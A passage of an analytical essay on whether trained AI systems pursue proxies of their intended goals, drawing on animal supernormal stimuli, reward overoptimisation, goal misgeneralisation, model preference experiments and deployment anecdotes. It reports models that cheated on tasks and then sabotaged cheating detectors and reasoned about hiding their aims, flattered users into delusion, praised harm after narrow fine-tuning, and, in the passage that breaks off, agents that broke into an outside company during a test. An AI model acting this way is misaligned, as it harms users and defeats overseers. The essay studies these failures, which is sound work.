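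Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males were responding to the bottle's colour and to light reflecting off small bumps in the glass. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz explains that the brown glass is similar in colour to a female. The bottle resembles her in only a few features.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from gulls. The test used four bottles and no females, so it shows that males will mount a bottle and stay on it, but not that they prefer it to a female. According to Scientific American, the researchers hypothesized that the bottle is a supernormal stimulus, and nobody had studied whether the bottles harmed the beetle population.

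Even so, resemblance offers little comfort, because the bottle has the features that attract males to females but can't produce young beetles. An AI trained on human approval might similarly want something that resembled approving people but included no actual people, like the tiny smiling faces in Yudkowsky's story. The male beetles spend their time on the bottle without being hostile to females.

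But gulls and beetles do not make their own supernormal stimuli; people painted the rod and threw away the bottle. Humans can look for better stimuli and manufacture them, so they are a closer comparison for a superintelligence.

### Ice cream, sucralose and contraception

Yudkowsky and Soares use three human inventions to make their case. Ice cream combines sugar and fat in a way that early humans never encountered. Sucralose, an artificial sweetener, tastes very sweet but supplies almost no energy. Contraception lets people have sex without having children. They argue that all of these would have been very hard to predict from what natural selection rewarded. They expect a powerful AI to invent "its own sucralose version of subservience", a line that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review of their book, *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*

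Contraception is the most useful example for the other-stimuli argument. It lets people have the pleasure of sex without the reproduction that led natural selection to favor that pleasure. Ice cream, by contrast, still provides the energy that a taste for sugar and fat helped our ancestors get.

In an online discussion of the book, one critic said these tastes are slightly odd but not alien. The critic argued that our ancestors liked berries because sugar was good for them, that ice cream isn't so far from berries, and that people don't want to eat jet fuel. It would be alien, the critic said, if everyone spent their lives eating as much sugar as they could without dying. Another participant replied that eating ice cream only seems normal because humans do it. The critic admitted putting the point badly, but still thought the comparison with evolution predicts AIs with weird preferences,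 not extremely bizarre ones.

The animal experiments partly support the critic. Gull chicks peck at a red rod, not at a random object. But a preference can miss what mattered without being bizarre. For example, sucralose tastes very much like sugar, but someone who ate nothing else would starve.

Children are a harder case for Yudkowsky and Soares. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, and most people still want children and love the ones they have. There are about eight billion humans, so human intelligence has so far helped our genes spread. Someone could reasonably conclude that a species can gain enormous power and still value much of what selection favored.

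But people don't pursue that target directly. As Bentham's Bulldog points out, a man who wanted to spread his genes would donate to sperm banks, and few men do. He also recalls an interview in which Yudkowsky suggested that smarter people might become more willing to create a happier and more capable child instead of passing on their own genes. Adoptive parents already love children who don't carry their genes. If parents could use technology to have healthier children with none of their DNA, many might do so, and in evolutionary terms those children would be a supernormal stimulus.

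In this comparison, humans correspond to the genes, since an AI fond of people might still replace them. It is too early to know how far humans will depart from what natural selection favored, because reliable contraception is only a few generations old and nobody can yet order a child to specification.

### How closely does training resemble evolution?

Bentham's Bulldog has several objections to treating evolution as a model of AI training. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, answers them in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. He first notes that the story of the AI that paints a barn doesn't mention evolution, so the argument for stray drives doesn't depend on the comparison.

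One objection is that evolution had no way to prepare humans for birth control, but developers can anticipate many kinds of unusual situations, test an AI in them and train it to behave well. Harms agrees that this is an important difference and a reason for some hope, but he doubts that AI companies are doing it properly or that it would be enough. He imagines a human mind that has been copied into a computer and then edits itself until all it wants is to work as an accountant. Almost nothing in a language model's training concerns how to treat such a being, just as nothing in our ancestors' lives concerned condoms. He isn't sure that developers can anticipate technologies that don't exist yet.

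Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most critical difference between evolution and AI training is that evolution selected for fitness, meaning success in leaving descendants, but not for caring about fitness. If it had favoured creatures that explicitly believed fitness was what mattered, humans would presumably believe that. Harms replies that reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because the reward depends on what a system does, not on what it believes. Bentham's Bulldog then explains that he was thinking of the people who run the training and try to find out whether the AI is really friendly.

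Harms is right about the reward, but he leaves out a difference in what the learner can understand. Nobody had the concept of a gene before the nineteenth century, so natural selection could hardly have given our ancestors a desire to spread their genes. A language model already has the concept of human welfare when developers start rewarding its answers, so training could turn that concept, or a rival one such as customer satisfaction, into a goal.

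Bentham's Bulldog also argues that training produces behavior closer to its target than evolution did. Even in their natural surroundings, animals often fail to do what would leave the most descendants, while AI agents rarely make mistakes in training. Harms thinks this comparison is unfair because most of these agents operate in much simpler environments than animals do. He adds that behavior that scores well in training may not be what people want.

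Before contraception existed, the drive for sex fitted the target of reproduction quite well, and observers would have had little reason to expect a problem. A close fit can therefore mislead, so the objection about closer fit depends on the objection about testing.

Bentham's Bulldog asks what in an AI corresponds to liking sex. He thinks evolution gave humans strong drives for things that correlated with reproduction, while developers optimise an AI directly for their aim. Harms answers by listing behaviours that correlated with good results in training but would make bad final goals, such as being polite, ending answers with a question, getting people to press the like button and telling them what they want to hear. These are plausible candidates, but listing them doesn't show that an AI wants any of them for its own sake. A chatbot might end its answers with questions out of habit and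 do nothing to create more opportunities for asking them.

### Breeding instead of evolution

Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison than natural selection, because developers shape an AI deliberately. He imagines breeding humans to be friendly and willing to accept correction, and thinks they would quite likely be friendly across the current range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thinks it might break down only at a level "very far beyond current human abilities".

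A MIRI staff member, speaking personally, answered with the example of tigers. Their bright orange coat hides them in a forest because their prey can't easily tell orange from green. Natural selection made tigers hard for deer to see but didn't act on how they look to humans. Training may likewise improve only the qualities that developers check and leave others to vary freely. Breeders also start with a dog or a human whose basic traits they already know, and they still get surprises. People bred pugs and bulldogs for their looks and got animals with breathing problems.

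Another participant replied that developers have more control than breeders in some ways. They can give a network billions of examples of the output they want for a particular input, whereas nobody could breed a dog to speak perfect English. The participant saw the danger as developers not knowing which examples to choose, rather than training giving chaotic results. The staff member agreed that networks' preference for simple solutions was some reason for hope, but thought developers should have to prove they had chosen the right examples.

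Breeding counts against the claim that selection can't produce a friendly mind at all. It offers less reassurance about superintelligence, which could lie in the range where Christiano thinks the method might fail. His estimate also assumes careful breeders who keep checking and correcting the result, and a system that had taken control could stop them from doing so. Still, if friendliness lasted well beyond human-level intelligence, friendly AIs might help people design safer successors before the method failed.

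### Would the argument condemn our own descendants?

Hanson objects that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument proves too much. As he reads it, nobody can predict what a mind will want once it leaves the conditions that shaped it, and most of the things it might want would lead it to kill weaker creatures. But natural selection and culture will also change human descendants. If we divide these descendants into a small group, "us", and a large group, "them", and can't predict what "they" will want, the same argument implies that "they" will kill "us". We would then have to prevent any large group of changed descendants from existing, whether or not they were machines.

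Some people told Hanson that AI differs from humans because it could change faster, or because human desires are less flexible. He replied that culture can also change human values quickly, so people are quite flexible too. He also thinks past training probably gives some information about an AI's later desires, and he doubts that people can influence an AI only at the beginning. They might have a long time to respond to what AIs do and reward the behaviour they like.

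The gull chicks support one of these doubts. Their past gives some information about what they will like, since red and contrast both attract them. But someone trying to protect gulls would need a more exact prediction, because the striped rod is also red and brings no food.

The best reply to Hanson, made in a comment on his review, is that valuable things can last if beings who care about them deliberately create other beings who care about them. Similarly, a skilled engineer can change an engine's design and keep the engine running, even though most ways of putting iron together don't make an engine and random changes to the blueprint will eventually ruin it.

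This reply explains why the argument may not apply to human descendants. Parents share most of their biology with their children and spend years raising them, so the change from one generation to the next is far from random. But the same reply could be made for AI, since developers also choose their changes deliberately and their systems learn from what humans have written. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have to show that developers understand their methods too poorly to preserve what people value. Hanson's objection still has some force for descendants in the far future, because nobody engineers how a culture gradually drifts over thousands of years.

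### One history and many possible AIs

Birds, fish and insects respond to supernormal stimuli, so the tendency to respond to a few features is not unique to humans. But all of these animals are products of natural selection, and they show only what individual drives respond to. Humans are the only species that has gained the power to remake the world around its drives, so any claim about what powerful minds do with that power rests on a single example that is still in progress.

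A single case can tell us little. If one species has become powerful and abandoned its target, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of two in three that the next will do the same. Even this figure depends on assuming that every possible rate of abandonment is equally likely in advance, which is the principle of indifference again, and that humans and AIs are two draws from the same process.

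The human case also does little to decide between the two sides, because both would expect it. Suppose one person expects AI training to miss its target because selection on behaviour usually produces proxies, and another expects it to succeed because developers can test an AI and correct it. Both would expect humans to invent contraception, since natural selection produces proxies and nobody was there to test or correct the results.

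Evolution shows that a mind need not want whatever selection rewarded. But animals usually prefer things close to the features that accompanied success in the past, so an AI trained on people's reactions seems more likely to want signs of approval than some arbitrary shape. This supports the distribution argument's premise that values cluster, but not its premise that the favoured values leave room for people.

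## Experiments: what trained networks respond to most and what they come to prefer

Biologists had to look for a gull chick's strongest stimulus by trial and error, but researchers can search for a neural network's much more systematically. They know every number inside the network, so they can calculate how a small change to any part of the input would change the output. They can also train the same network many times under slightly different conditions and compare what each version ends up pursuing.

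### The image that looks most like a lion

An image classifier gives an image a score for each label on a list, such as "lion" or "library", and converts the scores into probabilities. To find the image with the highest lion score, a researcher can start from random noise and calculate whether making each pixel slightly brighter or darker would raise the score. The researcher then changes every pixel a little in the better direction and repeats the process, which is called gradient ascent. The network, which was adjusted during training to fit a fixed set of images, does not change during this search.

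Tiny changes to an image can have a large effect because there are so many of them. A colour image 256 pixels on a side consists of 196,608 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If an invisible change to each number adds only 0.0001 to the lion score, changing them all adds nearly 20. A typical classifier rates a label that leads another by 20 as about 485 million times more probable.

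In the classic experiment, *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tested networks trained to classify photographs or handwritten digits. Gradient ascent and a search modelled on evolution both found images that no human could recognise but that the networks labelled with 99.99 per cent confidence. One network, for example, classified a patch of static as a lion with almost complete confidence.

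More recent work shows that the result depends on the search method. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) used CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a caption. Earlier searches of this kind had produced noise-like patterns. The new method built each image from layers ranging from a single block of colour to the full 224 by 224 pixels, and optimised them together. It produced high-quality pictures, although nobody had trained CLIP to draw. So CLIP had learned a good deal about what things look like, and the earlier patterns were meaningless partly because the searches could add fine detail that photographs don't contain.

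These experiments give some support to the premise that flourishing humans aren't among the options that best satisfy an AI's drives. They show that the highest-scoring input can be nothing like the examples people had in mind, and an AI looking for the best option would have no reason to search only natural-looking ones. But a classifier has no drives and only responds to what people show it, and a more capable system might recognise the static as static. The experiments also don't test whether the values of capable agents cluster.

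### Why generated faces have noses

Grace's comparison with generated faces, which nearly always have noses, is compatible with the static that scores as a lion, because the two kinds of network do different things. A face generator learns which images are common among real faces and then draws one at random, which is called sampling. The search for a lion instead tries to find the single image with the highest score.

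Sampling and maximising can give very different results even if the network has learned perfectly. Suppose a bent coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time, and somebody tosses it 1,000 times. A typical result has about 600 heads in no particular order. The single most probable sequence is 1,000 heads, because heads is the likelier result on every toss, but its chance is about one in 10^222, so nobody will ever see it. Even if a model of the coin is exactly right, its most probable sequence looks nothing like a normal series of tosses.

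Face generators therefore support the hopeful claim that a network can learn a complicated human target from examples. They don't show what would happen if a powerful system searched for the most face-like object it could make. Whether Grace's comparison is reassuring depends on how the AI chooses its actions. A chatbot usually samples its words from a learned distribution. The other-stimuli argument assumes that a superintelligence would instead maximise, as a system does when it compares a million plans and carries out the highest-scoring one. Many real systems do something in between, sampling a few human-like answers and keeping the best. How far they depart from ordinary behaviour depends partly on how many answers they compare.

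### Too much of a learned reward

Developers often optimise a language model against a reward model rather than human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this optimisation goes too far. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold-standard" reward model instead. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by generating several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. At each stage they could check whether the gold model's scores were rising too.

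It did at first, but eventually the gold score fell while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the model it started as. (It is the square root of a standard statistical distance called the KL divergence.) The numbers α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The curve peaks where log d equals α/β − 1. It returns to zero, its starting value, at a distance about 2.7 times as great. If the formula still holds at that distance, further optimisation makes the answers worse than those of the original model.

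Later methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model, have the same problem. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fitted their results well when GPT-4 judged the answers. In their experiments, models with less capacity relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer, but correcting for length did not remove the decline and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which a higher proxy reward strictly lowers the true one, and tries to predict how much it limits performance.

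Over-optimisation is direct evidence that a good proxy can become a bad one when it is optimised too hard. But the result is less alien than an image of static that a network labels as a lion. A model would naturally learn to favour length if people often prefer fuller answers, so these results also fit the view that training makes some proxies much likelier than others. The damage is also limited, since the model's answers are poor rather than useless, and developers can stop at the peak if they have a good enough measure of what they really want. Nobody has such a measure, or "gold model", for a superintelligence's plans.

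### The coin at the end of the level

A reward model is, in effect, a score that people have written down and can inspect. A system's own drives are harder to examine. The best-known attempt to separate a drive from its intended target is an experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) that uses the video game CoinRun. An agent starts at the left of a level and has to avoid monsters and other hazards to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, and nothing else was worth any. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put it in random places.

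The agents still jumped over obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but they often missed the coin. They had been rewarded for reaching the coin and had learned to reach the end of the level, which had always earned the same points. As with the painted barn, it became clear which drive the agents had only when the world changed.

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was placed randomly. The more often it was, the less often agents ignored the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with coins spread over only the last 20 per cent of each level, which was enough for agents to go after a coin anywhere. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained only with coins on the right explored new levels without being told its score on them. Its developers report that it learned to pursue the coin.

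The original result supports the premise that training can give a system drives aimed at something other than the intended target. It also supports clustering, because the agents pursued the most obvious thing that went along with the coin rather than something random. The later results favour the developers, because a modest change in the training data corrected the drive.

The correction worked because the researchers already suspected that the coin's position was the problem. They could move it safely and as often as they liked. These agents were also small networks that reacted to what was on the screen. They made no long-term plans and couldn't have guessed that someone was testing them.

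### What language models choose

Language models have much broader abilities, and researchers can ask them what they prefer. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave models many pairs of possible outcomes and recorded which outcome they chose from each pair. If a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, no ranking can represent its choices. But if its choices are mostly consistent, researchers can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, with higher numbers for the outcomes it prefers.

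Since models sometimes give different answers to the same question, each outcome also gets a standard deviation. The probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where μ is the average utility, σ its standard deviation, and Φ the area under a standard bell curve up to the given point. If A has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.6, and B has 0.5 and 0.8, the value in the outer brackets is 1 and the model should choose A about 84 per cent of the time.

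Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more coherent preferences, and that larger models' preferences were also more alike. This is the clearest experimental support for clustering, since values drawn independently at random would not grow more similar as models improved. The reason may be that large models learn from much the same human writing and their developers then train them further with similar methods. The result applies to AIs made in this way, and a company that trained a system mainly by trial and error in simulated worlds might get one with different preferences.

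Not all of the shared preferences were good. Some models' choices implied that lives in some countries are worth more than lives in others. No developer is known to have wanted this, so models may come to share values that nobody chose.

#### Are these preferences real?

The method only shows that one set of numbers summarises a model's answers. Williams (2026) points out in *Do bots feel bad?* that a utility function can describe choices without causing them. A thermometer's readings can likewise be summarised by a formula that the thermometer doesn't contain. A model might also be reporting what it judges valuable, or playing a character who has preferences.

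In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) asked models about their preferences, then compared the answers with what the models did when they could move around a virtual environment and choose topics of conversation. Stated preferences correlated reliably with behaviour. But the models' answers to questions about their welfare were generally not consistent when the researchers reworded the questions, and the researchers are unsure whether they measured welfare at all.

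Another check is to look for the preference inside the network and change it. Williams describes a 2026 experiment by Gilg and colleagues, who found a pattern of activity that tracked how much a model preferred each task. Strengthening the pattern could make the model choose a task it would normally have rejected, which suggests the pattern can help cause choices. But removing it hardly changed the model's ordinary choices, so the pattern is at most part of what drives them. The method also did not work on a larger model.

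These findings make it reasonable to treat the measured preferences as a rough guide to what current models choose. The preferences are a much weaker guide to lasting drives, because in most of these experiments the model only answers "A" or "B".

### Noise that beats a cure for cancer

If researchers can measure a model's preferences, they can also search for the input it prefers most. Ren and colleagues did this in *AI Wellbeing* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), the most direct laboratory test of the other-stimuli argument so far. They measured the preferences of 56 language models, then optimised text and images to be as strongly preferred as possible, and called the results "euphorics".

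The researchers first compared ordinary experiences. They gave a model two conversation transcripts, formatted as though it had taken part in both, and asked which had made it happier. They then scored each type of conversation using the same kind of calculation as Mazeika and colleagues, with a zero point between good and bad.

| Type of conversation | Score |
|---|---|
| Positive personal reflection | +2.30 |
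| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Coding or debugging | +0.70 |
| Tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| Helping with deception or fraud | −1.13 |
| Writing low-quality text for search engines | −1.17 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User trying to break the model's safety rules | −1.63 |

A kind and conscientious office worker might produce a similar list, as one would expect if human writing had shaped the model. But these are preferences about conversations rather than about the world, so the low score for a user in crisis could reflect either concern for people in trouble or a preference for not meeting them. A powerful system could satisfy the second preference without helping anyone.

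For images, the researchers started with noise and adjusted it using gradients, as in the lion example, optimising only for the model's stated preference between two options. *AI Wellbeing* reports that the finished images look like noise to people, but that the models describe kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces and, in one case, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby.

The numbers come from *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a detailed walk-through of the study. One model, Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, scored the starting image at about −2. The image's score passed that of the best natural photograph after about 75 of the 500 steps and levelled off near +4.5. The researchers then ranked 30 images together with 644 text descriptions. The euphoric images ranked above 97 to 100 per cent of the descriptions, including "cancer is cured" and "world hunger ends".

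In another test, a model chose among four options without being told what they led to. One produced euphoric images, one good natural images, one poor natural images, and one images optimised to be disliked. The model tried each option once and could then choose freely. Over 100 rounds, the three models tested chose the euphoric option 61, 78 and 82 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

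The results for text were less strange. The researchers used reinforcement learning to find the readable passages that models most preferred. The one they publish describes sunlight, fresh bread, friends, children laughing nearby and "loved one's hand in mine". The Center for AI Safety summarises the result as a preference for cosy afternoons over curing cancer. In what the researchers call "contrived settings", models chose such a passage over saving a human life.

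#### Alien, human or merely fooled?

The images resemble what Yudkowsky described in his story about smiling faces. A pattern that contains no people scores higher than good news about real people, and the model describes the pattern as a happy mother and child. An image optimised for one model has little or no effect on another, so knowing one model's strongest stimulus would not let anyone predict the next model's. These results support the premise that the best options may not include flourishing humans.

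The same results support clustering. The models describe the images as containing babies, pets and gardens, and the text they prefer is about a pleasant human life. These models have learned human ideas of what is good, but they don't reliably connect those ideas to real people, and people's survival depends on that connection.

Alternatively, the images may only be fooling the part of the network that produces the answer, as static fooled the lion classifier. Ren and colleagues reply that measures they hadn't optimised changed too. The model's own rating of its happiness rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, its writing became more cheerful, and its scores on tests of ability did not fall noticeably. Ren told Gioino (2026), in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, that this "points to the construct of wellbeing as a robust one". But all these measures come from one network processing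 one image. If the image makes the network register a laughing baby, cheerful answers should follow whether or not the network prefers anything.

Williams adds that models may have learned which conversations are appropriate, and that this could explain both their reports and their decisions to end unpleasant conversations. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, told Gioino that it is unclear whether the systems are expressing actual feelings or playing a character. The other-stimuli argument doesn't require feelings, because an indifferent system could be dangerous without any. Role-play is still relevant to it, since a character's taste for cosy afternoons might disappear when the system took on another role.

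The comparison with cancer is also less dramatic than it sounds, because the model was choosing between an image and a sentence saying that cancer is cured. Choosing the sentence would not have cured anyone, and the model may have had no reason to think it would. A fairer test would give a model control over something that really affects people and measure how much it would give up for a euphoric image.

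In one part of the study, the researchers offered euphoric images as a reward for complying with unsafe requests. Compliance rose, but usually by no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases by less than 5, so even a very strong stimulus didn't overcome everything else the models had learned. This is some evidence against the premise that nothing else in the system gives weight to people, or at least against the assumption that the strongest preference always wins. According to the walk-through, the limit may shift as models act more independently.

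Researchers, not the models, also searched for these images, using access to the network's internal workings that the models don't normally have. The study shows that strange maxima exist and that models will keep choosing one when it is offered, but not that a model would set out to find one. It would be useful to repeat the search with a method like *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, which favours natural-looking pictures. If that produced an equally preferred picture of real kittens, the noise would reflect the search method more than the models' preferences.

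### Narrow training, broad effects

Measurements like these describe a model at one moment, and further training can change it surprisingly fast. In early 2025 Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples, all about programming, in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects, praised Nazis or argued that AIs should enslave humans. It gave answers of this kind about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. On a wider set that the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6 per cent.

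A control experiment suggests why. The researchers used the same insecure code, but had users ask for it to teach a class on computer security. Those models did not become malicious, so the code itself can't have been the cause. The kind of character who would secretly give a user bad code seems to have mattered instead. Researchers at OpenAI later found patterns inside such models that were most active on text about morally dubious characters, and could turn the bad behaviour up or down by adjusting them. They also found that training on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model.

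This is striking evidence for clustering. There are countless ways to generalise from insecure code, and most would make no sense to a human reader. The models generalised to a familiar character, the villain, as one would expect if training selects among characters learned from human writing. But the result doesn't support the hopeful premise that the favoured values leave room for people. It doesn't support alien maxima either, because the other-stimuli argument predicts indifference to humans, and a villain who wants to enslave them is hostile.

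The original experiment was artificial, because no company would deliberately train an assistant to sabotage its users. Anthropic came closer to normal practice in November 2025. It gave a model information about how to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks that the company had used before and knew to be open to cheating. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage code meant to detect cheating and to reason about hiding its aims. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but some of the bad behaviour remained on longer tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the spread to other bad behaviour, even though the model went on cheating, so what the model took its cheating to mean apparently mattered more than the cheating itself.

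### Correcting failures on purpose

A few thousand examples can make a model worse, so a well-chosen set might improve one. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an automated agent that reduced flattery of users, political bias and some ways of breaking models' safety rules. In a larger study published in August, Anthropic gave versions of its model Claude the task of finding training methods to correct ten known failures in other models, including deception, flattery and compliance with attempts to get round safety rules.

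The automated researchers proposed a method, trained a model with it, looked at the results and tried again. For all ten failures, they found fixes that did not reduce the models' abilities. For deception, their best method closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 per cent for methods from experienced human researchers.

The study checked whether the fixes did more than teach a model to pass the test. The best methods also worked on tests that the automated researchers had not seen, and in simulated conversations where another AI tried over many turns to provoke bad behaviour. They still worked in larger models, up to 4.7 times the size of those used to develop them according to Anthropic's summary, or 4.5 times according to its full paper.

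This supports the part of the distribution argument that relies on developers. Developers want models to have certain values, and their methods can move a model towards those values, so AI values need not match what we would predict by counting possible goals. The automated approach could also improve as the models doing the research improve. These results provide little evidence about alien maxima, because Anthropic tested whether models stopped behaving badly and did not search for the inputs the models would prefer most.

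The gap between the models in this study and a superintelligence is also far larger than a 4.7-fold difference in size. And people had already noticed all ten failures and could score them. A model with an unrecognised drive might behave well on every test, as the agents did in CoinRun while the coin stayed at the end of the level, and the automated researchers would then have had nothing to correct.

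## Observation: what deployed systems show so far

Ordinary use puts a model in many more situations than researchers choose for laboratory experiments, and developers sometimes give a model almost no instructions to see what it does. If training produces stray drives, some should appear in these conditions. Models have behaved strangely in both settings, but people disagree about whether drives are the cause.

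### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

For its May 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had pairs of copies of the model talk to each other, with prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In at least 90 per cent of the conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness and their own existence, then thanked each other profusely. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of symbols or blank messages that stood for silence. Anthropic calls this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, meaning a state that conversations drift towards from many starting points. It reports that it had not trained the model to behave this way.

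Anthropic counted the words and symbols in 200 conversations of 30 turns each. The word "consciousness" appeared in every conversation, about 96 times on average. The table gives the counts for some of the symbols.

| Symbol | Conversations containing it | Average uses | Most uses in one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dizzy star | 65.5% | 29.5 | 511 |
| Glowing star | 57% | 16.8 | 295 |
| Folded hands | 42.5% | 13.1 | 136 |
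| Two hearts | 19% | 7.2 | 226 |
| Spiral | 16.5% | 15.0 | 2,725 |

One conversation contained roughly 91 per cent of the spirals, which weakens any comparison with squiggles. It had 2,725 of about 3,000, the total implied by an average of 15 across 200 conversations. Five out of six conversations had none.

Repeating a symbol does not show that a model prefers spirals to people, because nobody offered the copies a choice between the two. A language model also predicts each word from the text so far, so it often continues a repetitive pattern once one has started.

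In *Claude Finds God*, an interview with Asterisk magazine, Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish, who studied these conversations at Anthropic, discuss another explanation. Scott Alexander suggested that the conversations are a feedback loop, in which each copy of Claude, trained to be warm and curious, answers the other's warmth with a little more. Bowman thinks this is about right, and that 50 rounds of it produce mantras and spirals. Fish was surprised that nearly every conversation went to the same extreme, since Claude has many other tendencies that a loop could amplify. Clara Collier, one of the interviewers, pointed out that a loop should make the copies more and more manic, whereas they eventually calm down.

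They also discussed role-play. Developers leave much of the assistant's character undefined, so the model may fill in the rest from human writing. Two AIs that start discussing whether they are conscious would then be following a familiar story from that writing.

S.K., a commenter in the online debate, thinks the spirals show "an alien drive which mankind struggles to explain". S.K. notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o also developed a persona obsessed with spirals and told users to post about it on Reddit. But both companies' models learned from human writing, in which the spiral is an old mystical symbol, so they could share this habit without having an alien drive.

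Anthropic also observed that when the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, before they reached the mystical stage. That would be odd if they were trying to get there, although a model can't aim for a state it doesn't foresee. But the tendency also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of tests in which Claude had a specific task or role, so having nothing else to do can't fully explain it. In one of these tests, Claude began by planning a criminal network and ended with Buddhist phrases.

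### Flattery and delusion

Yudkowsky and Soares list many more cases in *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, another page of their online supplement. Some come from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as one in which an early version of Claude Opus 4 tried to write self-propagating malware. Others come from ordinary use. They cite Axios on the update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering, and New York Times reports from June and August 2025 on chatbots that drove users into delusion, psychosis and suicide.

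Some of their evidence is weaker than the rest. They describe a cult that formed around a chatbot based on a Llama model, citing an account by a user named Lily Ashwood. According to Ashwood, the chatbot's operators had turned on a "free will" setting and instructed it to blur reality and fiction. Its behaviour therefore shows little about what the model would do without such instructions.

The delusion cases are more informative. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a model will readily explain, when asked, that encouraging someone's delusions is harmful, yet may encourage them six hours into a conversation. They conclude that an AI can know what friendliness requires and not act on it. They allow that the model may temporarily lose access to what it knows, but think it is more likely pursuing a complicated mix of things, perhaps including a particular kind of user satisfaction.

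Critics see no evidence of alien drives in this behavior. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of the book, gives a commercial explanation for flattery, which is that it keeps people using a product and so makes the product more profitable. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, go through the main list of cases and argue that "human drives" explain every one better than alien drives do. For example, when xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", it was naming itself after a human being.

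These behaviours are recognisably human, which fits the distribution argument. But something other than a flourishing person can satisfy even a human drive better. Wanting approval is very human, and a user who has come to depend on a chatbot may give it more approval than a healthy user would.

A smaller example comes from the video game Minecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a post on the social network X according to which Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly walled players into a small box to "protect" them from threats. This is only an anecdote, but it has the same structure as the egg farm. The players were safer in the box, so putting them there would better satisfy a drive for their safety alone.

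### Prose for machines and goblins for everyone

The closest everyday example of a better stimulus involves literary taste. Yudkowsky and Soares report that GPT-5 writes terrible prose that other language models rate as delightful. They cite an article by Christoph Heilig, a researcher at the University of Munich, who collected examples of GPT-5's tortured metaphors and obscure phrasing. In a note, they describe his finding a little differently, saying the puzzle is that other models classify the bad writing as human-written. These are different standards, but in both cases the models give favorable ratings to prose that human readers dislike.

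GPT-5's prose resembles the striped rod that gull chicks prefer to a parent's bill. Language models learned what good prose looks like from human readers and writers, but GPT-5's writing meets the models' standard without satisfying those people. If a developer uses one model to grade another's writing, the over-optimisation that researchers have measured with reward models could appear in a product that people use. The prose is still recognisably an attempt at literature, so the models' taste has moved some way from ours but isn't arbitrary.

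Another case is less serious but better understood. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent. OpenAI traced the habit to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality accounted for only 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

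The developers had created a reward for playful, nerdy language. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, this reward unintentionally gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI thinks the developers made this worse by reusing some of the models' answers as training examples. They removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed an even stronger tendency to mention goblins. OpenAI then instructed the model to avoid mentioning them in Codex, its programming tool.

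This shows how rewards in training can lead to behaviour that nobody asked for. It does not show that the models want goblins, since a verbal habit need not be a drive. The case also partly supports the developers, because they found the cause and could remove it. But it took them from November to at least March, and they noticed only because everyone could read the goblin references.

### An attack aimed at a scorer

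In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, gave each agent a piece of software with a known weakness. To pass, the agent had to exploit that weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness didn't let anyone in.

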